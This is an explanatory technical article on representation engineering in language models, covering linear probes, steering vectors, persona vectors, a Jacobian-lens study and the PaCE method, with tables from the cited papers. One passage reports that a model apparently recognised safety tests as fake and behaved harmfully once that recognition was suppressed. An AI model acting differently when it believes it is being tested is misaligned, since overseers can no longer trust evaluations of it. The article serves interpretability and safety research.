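Termination resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers examine what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Recovery resembles rescue experiments in genetics, in which researchers put a gene back to see if the lost function returns.

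Zou and colleagues applied the first three tests to utility, meaning here how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used five methods to find directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. For correlation, they used each direction to predict which of two situations was better. For manipulation, they cut off 250 descriptions partway through and had the model finish each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier judged whether the ending with the direction added was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

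Logistic regression, an ordinary trained linear probe, predicted best, but its direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The first principal component did well on all three tests (prediction, steering and removal), as did k-means, which splits unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other. The difference in means, which requires labels, did best overall.

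A direction can therefore pass one test and fail another, so neither probe accuracy nor successful steering is enough evidence on its own. Termination results are also hard to interpret. Removing "Love" minus "Hate" might have no effect because the model also represents the same information along other directions. If removing a direction lowers accuracy, the edit may have damaged something else that shares the direction. A recovery test would help with the second problem, but this comparison didn't include one, and most of the other experiments in the paper test correlation or manipulation.

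### What the field still lacked

By 2025, researchers had applied representation engineering to a wide range of behaviours. Wehner and colleagues counted 17 experiments that succeeded in changing truthfulness and one that failed. For harmfulness, they counted 17 successes and no failures. They warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures, and that neutral investigations often find concepts a method can't control even though the original paper reported only successes.

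The experiments also left out much of what a user would need to know. Only 35% of the surveyed papers reported how steering changed the model's general abilities. Most papers tested a vector on texts similar to those used to find it, and many gave only the average effect, which can hide inputs on which steering backfires. There was also no benchmark for comparing complete methods across many kinds of concept.

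Most of the models were also small, typically with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that findings such as the advantage of middle layers may therefore not hold for larger models.

It is harder to check whether a method has found the right direction for honesty, because nobody knows independently where or how a model represents it. A benchmark can measure whether the model's answers become more honest, but not whether the direction is correct.

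Researchers have filled some of these gaps. The 2025 benchmark AxBench provides positive and negative examples for 500 concepts. Wehner and colleagues report that the difference in means did better on this benchmark than probes or principal component analysis, both at detecting concepts and at steering. But the benchmark's concepts are concrete topics, so the results may not apply to honesty or power-seeking. Sadeghi and Becker also match steering strengths, which makes it harder for a method to look good just by steering more strongly.

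Other methods adapt their edits to the input, as contrast vectors do, but with less computation. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe Conditional Activation Steering, which applies a vector only when the activation is similar enough to a second vector representing a condition. A developer could use it to make a model refuse legal questions while still answering all others.

Controlling several concepts at once remains difficult because the added vectors can interfere with one another and tend to harm the model's general abilities more than a single vector does. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues that reduces the interference by making the vectors perpendicular to one another and applying each only at some tokens.

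## Do these directions cause the model's behaviour?

A linear probe can read information that the rest of the network ignores, so only experiments that edit activations can show that a direction causes behaviour. A change in the output isn't enough, because a large push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Four results together would make a good case:

- The effect is graded. Small pushes along the direction have small effects and larger pushes have larger ones.
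- Removing the direction weakens the behaviour. If it doesn't, the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way.
- Random directions of the same length have much less effect.
- Unrelated behaviour hardly changes. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false, but it hasn't become more truthful in any useful sense.

### Pushing attention heads towards truth

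Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited the outputs of individual attention heads, a smaller part of the network than the residual stream. Each attention block has several heads, and each head collects information from other tokens and adds its own output to the residual stream. Li and colleagues paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran LLaMA-7B on these pairs and trained a separate linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many did no better than chance, but the best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

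They then edited only the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them. At every new token, the output x of each chosen head changes by

x → x + ασθ

where θ is a direction of length one for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's readings along θ. The strength α therefore counts standard deviations. The score below is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to comment. The last column shows how far the edit moved the next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

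| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | Change on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The random directions hardly raised the score, but they also disturbed the model very little. The difference in means changed the next-token probabilities over ten times as much. The random pushes may also have been shorter, because σ depends on the direction. A fairer control would strengthen the random pushes until they disturbed the model as much as the difference in means did. Sadeghi and Becker matched disturbance in this way when they compared steering vectors.

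As α increased, the score rose and then fell because the model said "I have no comment" more often. At moderate strength, with the same directions and settings, accuracy also rose on tests of general knowledge: from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This suggests that the directions represent something broader than the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

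None of the main experiments removes the directions. Removing one direction per head might have left some of the relevant information in place, since a second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance.

### Equal accuracy, unequal effect

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 stores the truth value of simple statements. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and then on a false version with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". During the second run, they replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the first. Replacing activations at the end of the false statement, including its full stop, made the model more likely to label it "TRUE".

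They then looked for truth directions in activations at that position, using several methods and sets of statements, and added each vector while the model judged translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". The size of the effect is

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", for false statements with the edit, false statements without it, and true statements. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did the genuinely true ones.

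| Texts used to find the direction | Method | Effect, 13 billion parameters | Effect, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Cities, with negations | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
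| Likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Marks and Tegmark report that probes from the three methods were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the smaller model, the difference-in-means direction from the city statements had six times the effect of the logistic regression direction. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how strongly its direction affects the output.

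Some of this gap probably comes from the vectors' different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The difference-in-means vector is the whole difference between these averages, while the logistic regression vector is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the logistic regression vector is half as long.

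The last row of the table complicates the claim that these are truth directions. Its direction comes from texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one, so it should represent how probable a text is. It still had an effect of about 0.7, although its probe did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it had this effect because true Spanish statements are nearly always the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. If so, tests on these statements can't show whether an edit changes the representation of truth or of probability.

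Negated statements would better test whether the interventions act on truth or on probability. For statements like "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'goat'", the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, so a push towards probability should make the model label true statements as false, while a push towards truth should not. The intervention results don't yet separate truth from probability, although the probe results do, since probes trained on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in both models.

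### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, avoided choosing a steering coefficient. They ran a model on two texts with opposite sentiment and transferred only the reading along a direction v of length one:

z → z + (z′ · v − z · v)v

Here z is an activation from one text and z′ is the matching activation from the other. The edit leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, and the new reading is one the model produced for a real text.

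They derived their directions from a few dozen adjectives in artificial film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". One method, distributed alignment search, trains v so that the transfer changes the output as much as possible. The other methods use only the activations. The table shows how often the transfer reversed the predicted sentiment in Pythia-1.4b, at each method's best layer.

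| Direction | Artificial reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The removal test used real reviews that a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, had classified correctly. Projecting out the trained sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Projecting out random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

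The random control is weaker than it looks because a random direction in a d-dimensional space contains, on average, only 1/d of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing. A stronger control would project out a direction that represents something else, such as topic, but along which activations vary as much as they do along the sentiment direction.

The model stored much of the sentiment at punctuation. Projecting out the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, Tigges and colleagues also compared editing a phrase such as "John hates parties" with editing the comma after it. Both edits had about the same effect on the model's prediction of how John felt. When they added 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, editing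 the punctuation had a 15% larger effect than editing the phrase. An edit that covers only emotional words can therefore miss much of the information the model uses.

They also added increasingly negative multiples of the direction to GPT-2's activations, and the model's continuations of a glowing film review gradually became more negative but stayed coherent. So the study meets three of the four conditions, though it includes few results on unrelated behaviour.

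Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction could split into several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this up by testing whether the way a text expresses sentiment changes its representation beyond the shared direction. It uses pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment.

### Vectors that start a task

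If a prompt lists a few words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a language model will often supply that word's opposite. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for a vector that identifies the task.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first recorded each attention head's average output over many prompts for one task. It then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the intact prompts. In GPT-J, ten heads did the most to restore the right answers across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

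Adding this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, made models perform the task without good examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly when given ten good examples.

| Prompt | GPT-J, without → with vector | Llama 2 70B, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% → 90.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |
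| No examples | 5.5% → 57.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and in 67.7% with it.

A function vector must affect how later layers process a word, rather than simply moving the word to its answer, as the offsets between word vectors were supposed to. If adding v to the vector for "hot" gave the vector for "cold", and adding it again gave "hot", then v would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors stopped working when added in late layers, which fits this explanation.

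Another possible explanation is that the vector just makes a list of likely answers more probable. Applying the model's output step to the vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" as top tokens. New vectors that favoured the same 100 tokens by the same amounts tested this explanation, which random vectors would not do. The new vector for capitals still scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so the list explains much of the effect for that task. But for antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

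Some function vectors can even be combined like word vectors. The sum

(capital of the first country in a list) + (last item) − (first item)

gave a vector for naming the capital of the last country. It was right 60% of the time, while GPT-J with ten examples managed only 32%. The same recipe for antonyms scored 7%, compared with 25% with examples.

Replacing the head outputs is close to Zou and colleagues' recovery test, since it restores one part of the network's activity after shuffling has damaged the prompt. But GPT-J still scored 39.1% with shuffled answers, so the damage was incomplete. The main experiments also don't remove function vectors when the prompt is intact, so they don't show how much the model depends on these vectors.

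### Character traits

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions for three unwanted traits, which they call evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and for others such as politeness and humour. Their automated method needs only a definition of the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the method and describes its main steps. A model answers questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and a judge model helps to filter the answers. The persona vector at each layer is the difference between the mean activations for answers with the trait and those for answers without it.

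When Chen and colleagues added these vectors, the model gave evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Their paper, *Persona vectors*, describes this as evidence of cause and effect. This result is good evidence that the vectors can produce the traits, but it doesn't show that each vector represents only its own trait.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector made from examples of sycophancy with ready-made role vectors, each the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Using ten random vectors of equal length as a baseline, it reports that the role vectors reduce sycophancy about as well as the purpose-made one. A model may therefore become less sycophantic because it has left its usual character, not because the edit found a sycophancy direction. By comparison, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models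 depends largely on a single direction.

Persona vectors have uses besides steering a finished model. Developers can monitor a model's activations along them during conversations to notice when its character changes. They can also use them to screen training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on model training, describes measuring how far the activations for a training example differ from the original model's along a persona vector. Examples with a large difference are likely to teach the trait, including some that a filter based on the text alone would miss.

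Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the model's answers have a reading of 2 along the sycophancy vector, while the training answers have a reading of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the model's reading towards 5. Adding the missing 3 during training should reduce this change, so the reading should return to about 2 once the vector is removed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that the method nevertheless changed how models refuse requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. Earlier checks had measured only general ability, so they couldn't have detected this effect.

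### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They looked for the activations behind concepts that the model could name if asked.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives J that describes how a small change δ in an activation changes the final activations, by approximately Jδ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. If u is the output vector for a word, then

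v = Jᵀu

is the direction in which a small push raises that word's score fastest, on average. Because of the averaging, v can represent a word that the model might say later, even if it isn't about to say it now.

In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" ranked high in the lens. They measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered "rugby". In a larger test with 14 categories, they chose each new word from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved it into the top five in 88% of trials.

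By itself, this is partly circular, because the vector for "rugby" is by definition one that makes "rugby" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived concept vectors in another way. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into two parts, the best approximation using at most 16 lens vectors and whatever remained. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, exchanges along the approximation succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

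Even that 5% seems to have come through the lens vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues held the activation's lens readings at their unedited values, the remainder's effect fell to zero. Comparing the lens vectors with the remainder is a stricter test than comparing them with random directions, because the remainder is most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the activations. The test still favours the lens vectors somewhat, since it measures which word the model says.

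When the researchers suppressed the lens vectors, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning, so the suppression was fairly selective. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model worked, which suggests that the model had detected the test. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Most outside researchers can't repeat these experiments because they lack access to Claude's activations, but *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

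### States the model never enters by itself

An edit can also work by pushing the model into a state it never enters by itself. Suppose the reading r along some direction stays between −2 and 2 on all ordinary texts, and a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, r − 10). The neuron then outputs 0 on all those texts. Adding 15 to r activates it and changes the model's output, and adding 20 changes the output more. A random push of the same length does nothing. The direction therefore has a graded effect, and a larger one than the random control, although it plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Projecting it out would reveal this, because the behaviour would stay the same.

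This matters for the claim that the model itself uses the direction, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Inference-Time Intervention is the most exposed to this objection. Its probe on the best head is 83.3% accurate. If the readings for true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width, that accuracy implies that their centres are about two standard deviations apart. The edit moves each head's output by 15 or 20 standard deviations. The better scores on other tests suggest that the model still works well after the edit, but they don't suggest that it ever reaches such states by itself.

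Marks and Tegmark's vectors are about as long as the natural gap between activations for false and true statements, so they are much less likely than longer vectors to push activations outside their normal range. However, they add the vector at several positions and layers, so the total change may be larger than the gap. Their activation patching avoids this problem because every replacement comes from a real run of the model, but it only locates the information and doesn't identify the direction that carries it.

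Transferring a natural reading, as Tigges and colleagues did, can still produce an unnatural activation. Suppose positive texts have the activation (1, 0) and negative texts (−1, 0). Later layers ignore the first entry and respond only to the second, which is always 0 on ordinary texts. Now take v = (0.6, 0.8). The readings are 0.6 for positive texts and −0.6 for negative ones, so transferring the positive reading to a negative text gives

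(−1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.28, 0.96)

The second entry is now 0.96, so the output changes for a reason that never arises on real texts. Projecting out v has the same problem because it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.64, 0.48).

A method that trains v to change the output could find this direction, but the difference in means could not, because here it is (2, 0), whose second entry is zero. For sentiment, the difference-in-means figures are therefore safer. That direction reversed 81.8% of predictions on artificial reviews but only 17.4% on real ones. Tigges and colleagues also warn that distributed alignment search can produce unusual activations.

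Their removal test used the trained direction too, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But they also replaced each comma's whole activation with the average for commas, which doesn't involve a sentiment direction. Accuracy fell by 19 points, almost the same as the 18 points lost when they projected out the direction at commas, so the model probably uses sentiment stored there.

The step that selects attention heads for a function vector uses their average outputs on real prompts, so the model's activity stays fairly close to normal. Adding the finished vector to a prompt without examples is less natural. It would still be surprising if an accidental state made the model give the right opposites for words that weren't used to make the vector.

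Monitoring with persona vectors partly answers the objection, though steering with them doesn't. If readings along a vector rise and fall with a trait in ordinary conversations, the model's activations move along that direction without steering, though they might never move as far as steering pushes them.

When Gurnee and colleagues swap "soccer" and "rugby", they use amounts already present in the activation. The experiment that holds lens readings at their unedited values uses values the model had just produced for the same prompt. Suppressing many lens vectors at once is harder to defend, because a model may never be without all of them in normal use. The model still wrote fluently under this suppression, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its trouble with complex reasoning, but harder tasks may be easier to disrupt.

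## How does PaCE separate many concepts in one activation?

Most of the edits described so far change an activation along one direction at a time, but a single token's activation reflects many concepts at once. Unless the directions for these concepts are perpendicular, moving the activation along one also changes the readings of others. *PaCE* (Parsimonious Concept Engineering; Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposed writing each activation as a weighted sum of directions for thousands of known concepts, then deleting only the unwanted terms.

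The PaCE paper describes two problems with existing methods. Adding or subtracting a vector requires choosing a strength, and the right strength depends on how much of the concept the prompt already contains. Projecting out a direction avoids this choice, but it also removes whatever the direction shares with other concepts.

### A dictionary of 40,000 words

Luo and colleagues took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text, as their concepts. For each one, GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios, using facts retrieved from Wikipedia to make them more varied. These scenarios form PaCE-1M, a dataset of over 1.2 million texts. Luo and colleagues then put each scenario into a template with an instruction to consider the concept, ran it through the model to be steered, and recorded the last token's activation at 19 layers.

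PaCE finds the direction for "college" at one layer with Zou and colleagues' reading method. It takes the differences between activations for scenarios about colleges and activations for scenarios about other words, and uses their first principal component as the direction. The method has the same weakness here. The other words range from "bird" to "murder", so the differences vary a lot for reasons unrelated to colleges, which are similar for every word in the list. If those reasons explained most of the variation, the 40,000 directions would all be nearly identical. They aren't, so the method must capture something about each word. The difference in means would probably have been safer, and a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers uses it.

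For each task, GPT-4 then sorts the concepts into benign and undesirable ones. If the task is to make replies less harmful, "harmful" is undesirable, while "bird" and "laptop" are benign. PaCE removes the 50 concepts that GPT-4 ranks as most undesirable. The sorting happens once, before any user writes a prompt, and a developer with a new goal only has to repeat this step. However, GPT-4 judges only the words, so the sorting won't reveal whether the direction labelled "harmful" has little effect on harmful behaviour in the steered model.

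### Taking an activation apart

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the concept directions v₁, …, vₙ, all of length one. For an activation z, PaCE looks for weights c₁, …, cₙ that minimise

½|z − Dc|² + α[τ Σ|cᵢ| + ½(1 − τ) Σcᵢ²]

The first term measures how far the weighted sum Dc is from z. The sum of absolute values, or L1 penalty, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The sum of squares, called the L2 or ridge penalty, spreads weight over similar directions instead of giving it all to one. A mixture of the two is called an elastic net. The parameter α sets the overall strength of the penalties, and τ sets the share of L1. Luo and colleagues used α = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, so the penalty is mostly L1.

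The experiments used directions for 10,000 of the 40,000 words, but an activation in the larger of the two tested models has only 5,120 entries. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same activation, so some penalty is needed to choose among them. Sparse coding picks one on the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one activation. The model may also store more features than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

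PaCE then subtracts the undesirable terms:

z → z − Σ cᵢvᵢ, summed over the undesirable concepts

This leaves in place the residual z − Dc, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain. Engineers who use sparse coding to clean up noisy signals usually discard the residual. Luo and colleagues keep it because it may contain useful information, such as grammar, that the dictionary doesn't cover.

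Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "apple" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a text about a red apple has the activation

(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

We want to remove "red" and keep "apple".

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Amount of red | Amount of apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Project out red | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 × red | (−0.4, 0.8) | −1 | 1 |
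| Decompose and delete red | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns give the weights of red and apple that add up to the edited activation. Projecting out red removes too much, because part of the apple direction lies along red. The result, (0, 0.8), equals an apple minus 0.6 of red and points about 37 degrees away from a plain apple. Decomposition leaves exactly the activation of a plain apple. Subtracting red once would also work here, but a text with twice as much red would need twice the strength.

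Geometrically, the decomposition moves the activation parallel to red until it reaches the line through apple. This is an oblique projection rather than the usual right-angle one. The result's dot product with the red direction is still 0.6, the same as for a plain apple, so it can't measure how much red remains. As with "cat" and "happy" earlier, measuring that requires a dot product with a vector perpendicular to the other direction, here apple, which gives 0.

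The penalties make the real edit slightly less exact than this. With PaCE's settings, both weights are about 0.97 instead of 1, so about 3% of the red remains.

### A new entry can cancel the edit

Now suppose the dictionary has a third entry, "cherry", whose direction happens to be parallel to the activation for the red apple. Scaled to length one, it is (0.894, 0.447). There are now two simple ways to write the same activation:

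- 1 × red + 1 × apple, with weights that sum to 2
- 1.79 × cherry

The L1 penalty is lower for cherry alone. The full formula with PaCE's values of α and τ also gives all the weight to cherry, so deleting red changes nothing, even though the activation is the same as before. If GPT-4 had marked "cherry" as undesirable, the deletion would have removed nearly the whole activation, including the part that represents apple.

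The weights describe an activation relative to a particular list of words, so a different list can give different weights for the same activation. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the weights as an accurate interpretation of how an input is composed.

The PaCE paper uses the same property to argue that PaCE handles ambiguous words well. According to the paper, sparse coding of a sentence about killing time should choose entries such as "spend" and "time" over "kill", so that PaCE leaves the harmless meaning alone. That may well happen, but the paper doesn't measure it. For the same reason, if a harmful request has an activation close to some benign entries, sparse coding may choose those and leave nothing to delete.

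The paper's comparisons raise doubts about how much sparsity contributes. Safety was measured by a scorer that rates each reply from 0 to 1. PaCE scored 72.0% with the chosen mixture of penalties, 66.5% with only the L1 penalty, which does most to keep the number of concepts small, and 68.9% with only the ridge penalty, which gives nearly every concept some weight. A different method, which picks concepts one by one, scored 63.1% when limited to 50 concepts and 70.8% when allowed 200. If each activation consisted of a few concepts from the list, we wouldn't expect a limit of 50 to lower safety so much. One explanation is that a longer sum includes more of the undesirable concepts, so PaCE removes more of them.

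Oblique projection can also be used without a large dictionary. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) starts from labels for the concept to remove and the task to protect. Its projection makes the concept impossible to predict with a linear rule, leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged, and changes the activations least among all edits that do both. This avoids the cherry problem because it uses no list of other words, but it protects only the labeled task.

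### Is vector addition a special case?

Luo and colleagues claim that both older methods are special cases of their formula. This is correct for projection. If the dictionary contains only the undesirable directions and there is no penalty, then Dc is the part of z that lies in the span of those directions, and subtracting it from z is ordinary projection.

The claim about vector addition is weaker than it looks. Take a dictionary with a single direction v of length one and a ridge penalty of strength λ. The weight that minimises |z − cv|² + λc² is

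c = (z · v)/(1 + λ)

as they derive in an appendix. This weight is proportional to the reading z · v, so the size of the edit changes with the input, whereas vector addition always adds or subtracts the same amount. Here is what happens to three activations with λ = 1, compared with subtracting v once:

| Reading before | After subtracting v | After the ridge edit | After projecting out v |
|---|---|---|---|
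| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The ridge edit halves every reading, so it is a partial projection. It also moves the last activation in the opposite direction from vector subtraction. The appendix shows only that for any one activation with a nonzero reading, some λ gives an edit of any chosen size towards zero. To subtract the same amount from every activation, we would have to choose a new λ each time, and sometimes a negative one, which rewards large weights instead of penalizing them. The formula doesn't support the main text's claim that setting λ equal to the steering strength is enough.

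The third row of the table also matters for PaCE, because its weights can be negative. A negative weight for "harmful" may mean that the activation already lies on the harmless side, in which case deleting that term would move it towards harm. PaCE can't check for this, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and either end of the direction could represent "harmful".

In practice, PaCE is closer to vector addition than the theory suggests. To save time, the program solves for the weights only once per prompt, just before the model writes its first new token, and reuses them for the rest of the reply. Because the weights and directions are both fixed, PaCE subtracts one fixed vector per layer throughout the reply. Each vector is fitted to the prompt but not to anything the model writes afterwards.

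### What PaCE did to Llama 2

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The main test used prompts that were designed to trick the model into harmful replies and on which the unedited model had scored below 50% for safety. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose as the researchers developed the method.

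| Dictionary | Concepts removed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A few emotions | "disgust" | 50.2% |
| 10,000 words | "harmful" | 57.6% |
| 10,000 words | a cluster of 27 words such as "murder" and "cruelty", chosen by hand | 62.3% |
| 10,000 words | the 10 that GPT-4 ranked worst | 65.1% |
| 10,000 words | the 50 that GPT-4 ranked worst | 76.5% |

The starting score of 50.2% already includes a small edit, so the unedited model isn't in the table. The largest single change, more than 11 points, came from removing 50 concepts instead of 10.

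This makes the comparison with other methods hard to interpret, because vector subtraction and projection each removed only the concept "harmful", while PaCE removed 50 concepts. Over the nine categories of harm in the main comparison, projection averaged about 59% on the smaller model. PaCE scored 57.6% when it also removed only "harmful". The two figures may not come from exactly the same prompts, but they suggest that PaCE's advantage comes more from removing many concepts than from the decomposition.

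Luo and colleagues argue that subtracting or projecting out 50 vectors one after another, without first decomposing the activation, would move it far from its original value and damage the text. This is plausible, especially for subtraction at a fixed strength. But projecting out all 50 directions together would remove at most 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the larger model. Comparing PaCE with this edit would have shown how much the other 9,950 concepts in the dictionary contribute.

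The methods performed similarly on another kind of attack, in which a computer search finds a string of characters that makes the model comply. On the 7-billion-parameter model, vector subtraction scored 94.5%, projection 92.8% and PaCE 96.7%. Luo and colleagues suggest that these attacks involve simpler concepts than prompts built on stories and role play, and that a single direction is therefore enough.

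A safety edit is less useful if it makes the model worse at other tasks, so the researchers also tested the edit on MMLU, whose questions are harmless.

| Method | MMLU, 7 billion parameters | MMLU, 13 billion parameters | Seconds per response, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.4% | 54.9% | 12.4 |
| Vector subtraction | 29.0% | 51.6% | 16.3 |
| Projection | 34.1% | 52.9% | 143.7 |
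| PaCE | 37.1% | 54.1% | 44.8 |

PaCE did the least damage of the three edits, lowering the larger model's score by less than one point and the smaller model's by 6.3 points, but it made each response take 3.6 times as long. The time for projection must be due to the implementation, since projecting out one direction takes only a dot product and a subtraction.

PaCE also made biographies more accurate by removing 50 concepts related to hallucination. On one set of people, it raised the larger model's factual score from 44.1 to 64.8. Just telling the model to avoid those concepts raised the score to 61.6.

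### What clusters of concepts show

Luo and colleagues also used the dictionary to map the activation space. They reduced the larger model's 10,000 concept vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. "College", "university" and "institute" landed near one another, and countries formed a separate group from cities. The nearest vectors to "love" included "affection" and "friendship". They conclude that the activation space has semantic structure, which seems right.

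But the clustering of concept vectors on the UMAP map is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. GPT-4's scenarios about colleges resemble its scenarios about universities, and similar texts tend to produce similar activations, so the two vectors would be close together whether or not the model represents either concept as a direction. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, would also look like a cluster. UMAP distorts the space, so straight lines in the original may not be straight on the map. Testing for directions would require checking whether the "college" vector predicts which new texts are about colleges, or whether adding it makes the model write about them.

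In a second, more relevant analysis, the researchers looked for groups of vectors, with each group near its own linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. They sorted the vectors into 200 groups, many with clear themes such as names, money, or food and drink. This is some evidence that related concepts share a few dimensions, but the researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and the analysis used one vector per word, not the activations of individual texts. As Lee and colleagues argue, a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. Here the dataset consists of scenarios written by GPT-4.

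The clusters also cause a problem for PaCE. If "murder" and "kill" have nearly parallel directions, the decomposition can shift weight from one to the other and still fit the activation almost as well, so deleting only one may have little effect. This may be why removing whole groups of concepts worked better than removing "harmful" alone.

### Directions learned without labels

PaCE begins with a list of words and finds a direction for each. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse. It learns a dictionary from the activations alone, and people work out afterwards what the directions mean. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation z into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

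f = σ(Wz + b)

ẑ = Df + b′

In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to make |z − ẑ|² + λΣ|fᵢ| small on average over many activations. Training needs no labels, because z is both the input and the correct output. Each column of D is a direction, usually called a feature.

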